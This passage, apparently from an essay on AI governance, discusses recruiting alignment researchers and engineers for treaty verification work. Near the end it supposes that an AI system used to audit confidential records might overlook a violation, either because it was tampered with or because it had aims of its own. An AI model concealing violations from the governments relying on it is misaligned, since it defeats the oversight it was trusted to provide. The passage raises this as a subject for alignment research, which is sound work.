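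Engineers from outside the field may be harder to recruit than alignment researchers, because chip companies and trading firms pay well and most of their engineers have no particular fear of AI. Alignment researchers have already decided that the danger is worth a career, and some would accept a lower salary to work on it. An alignment researcher who knows the field well might contribute more by recruiting and managing two good engineers than by doing mediocre engineering.

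Alignment researchers are also the natural candidates for some jobs in verification. A cap on capabilities research works only if somebody can tell that research apart from safety research, and a treaty that permits some training requires people who can judge whether a proposed training run is dangerous. Participants at AViD also discussed having AI systems analyse confidential records and report only the results. Both governments would have to trust such a system not to overlook a violation, whether because someone had tampered with it or because it had aims of its own, and testing whether it would do so is alignment research.
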